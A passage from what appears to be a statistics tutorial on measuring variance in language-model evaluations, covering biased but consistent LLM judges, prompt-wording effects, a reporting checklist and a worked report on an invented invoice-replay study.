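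To detect this, the analyst calculates each user's run variance separately. With 12 tasks and five runs, a user whose true variance is 100 should get an estimate between about 64 and 144 in 95% of studies, if the scores follow a bell curve. Estimates near 50 and 300 are clearly different. The report can then give separate figures for the two groups, or the analyst can fit a model that gives each user a different run variance. Reading the erratic users' prompts also helps, since one missing instruction may explain most of the variation.

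Tasks can differ in the same way. In the April version of Messing's analysis, the remaining variance was 0.001 for responses about specialized advice and 0.033 for those about sex crimes. Yes-or-no verdicts make some of these differences inevitable, because they vary little when nearly all the responses are safe. In Żatuchin's data, 92% of the scores were exactly zero and the English scores varied much more than the rest, so the standard model fits them only roughly.

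### Reliable scores can still be wrong

Nine of the 12 judges in Sunkavalli's study were consistent enough to reach a dependability of 0.80 with a single run. Yet their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human grades but failed under one strict judge. Running that judge more times would have produced the same harsh grades.

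Correcting the judge for its average difference from human grades on 100 essays reduced the wrong failures to 10%, but 16% of the essays then passed wrongly. The human grades came from practice websites and contain errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A judge's preference for certain replies is harder to find than its strictness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives the example of a judge that favors an answer because of its position and can do so with perfect consistency. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated grades, yet they still agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. The preference appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human grades with the length of the text. Each standard deviation of extra length raised the model's grade by 0.23 points relative to the human grade, on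 a 0-to-5 scale.

The invoice team can do the same with a sample of expert-graded replies. It should also report the scorer's two kinds of error separately. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it would make a product look better than it is.

### Predicting the effect of training or a fixed prompt

The spread between users doesn't show whether training would help, and it may not change even if training works. If training raised every employee's score by 10 points, the average would rise from 68 to 78, but the user component would still be 40. Krajcsi describes a well-known example from psychology, the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the color of a word's ink when the word names another color. Even small samples show the delay clearly, although its length varies little between people.

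Removing a source of variance also does not guarantee better results. If training made all users equally skilled, the variance of a single score would fall from 400 to 360 and its standard deviation from 20 points to about 19. The average might rise to the best user's level, or it might stay at 68 if the strongest users got worse. The randomized trial described earlier would show whether training raised the average.

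Messing's figure of less than 0.5% for prompt wording covers a few paraphrases of one instruction. A language model wrote them, and they may be more alike than versions written by people. His April version's conclusion that "Prompt engineering is not the bottleneck" goes further than the data, because an instruction with clearer rules for borderline cases might bring the judges closer together. Such an instruction might also reduce agreement. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, the models agreed less on specificity when the prompt told them exactly what to count. A team that wants to know whether a new template helps has to run it on the same tasks as the old one.

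### What to report

Kishore's tutorial includes a reporting checklist for studies that use language models as graders. The list below adapts it to studies with users and adds the checks above.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the result is meant to cover, and which factors are fixed or random |
| Model | Exact version, dates, settings, system prompt and tools |
| Tasks | Number, source, selection and range of difficulty |
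| Users | Number, recruitment, relevant experience, training and unfinished sessions |
| Wordings | Full text, how the team checked that they were equivalent, and any it rejected |
| Runs | Number per combination, and how many outputs were unusable and how the team scored them |
| Scorer | Version or qualifications, instructions, agreement on repeated grading, and both kinds of error |
| Components | Variances with intervals, standard deviations in points, and shares of a stated total |
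| Checks | Results with each user or wording left out, and run variance for each user |
| Materials | Prompts, raw outputs and code, as far as privacy allows |

The scorer's version matters as much as the model's. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average grade by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. For the last row, Kishore advises getting consent for automated processing and removing identifying details before sending people's texts to a commercial service. Both precautions also apply when replaying employees' prompts.

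Here is a short report on the invented replay study:

> In November 2026, the team tested model A, version 2.1, at its default settings. Ten bookkeepers from one company each wrote opening prompts for the same 12 invoice folders, one per folder. The team sent each prompt to the model five times, and a program scored the 600 replies from 0 to 100 against a checked answer key. The mean was 68, with a standard error of 2.2 points for these folders and 4.6 for new ones.
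>
> | Source | Variance (95% interval) | Share of single-score variance |
> |---|---|---|
> | Tasks | 200 (98 to 609) | 50% |
> | Users | 40 (17 to 175) | 10% |
> | User-by-task | 60 (43 to 91) | 15% |
> | Runs | 100 (88 to 114) | 25% |
>
> Users typically differed from the average by about 6 points. With any one user left out, the estimated user variance was between 29 and 46. These differences reflect what people typed. The study didn't test how well they would check the replies, include people without bookkeeping experience, or show what training would achieve.
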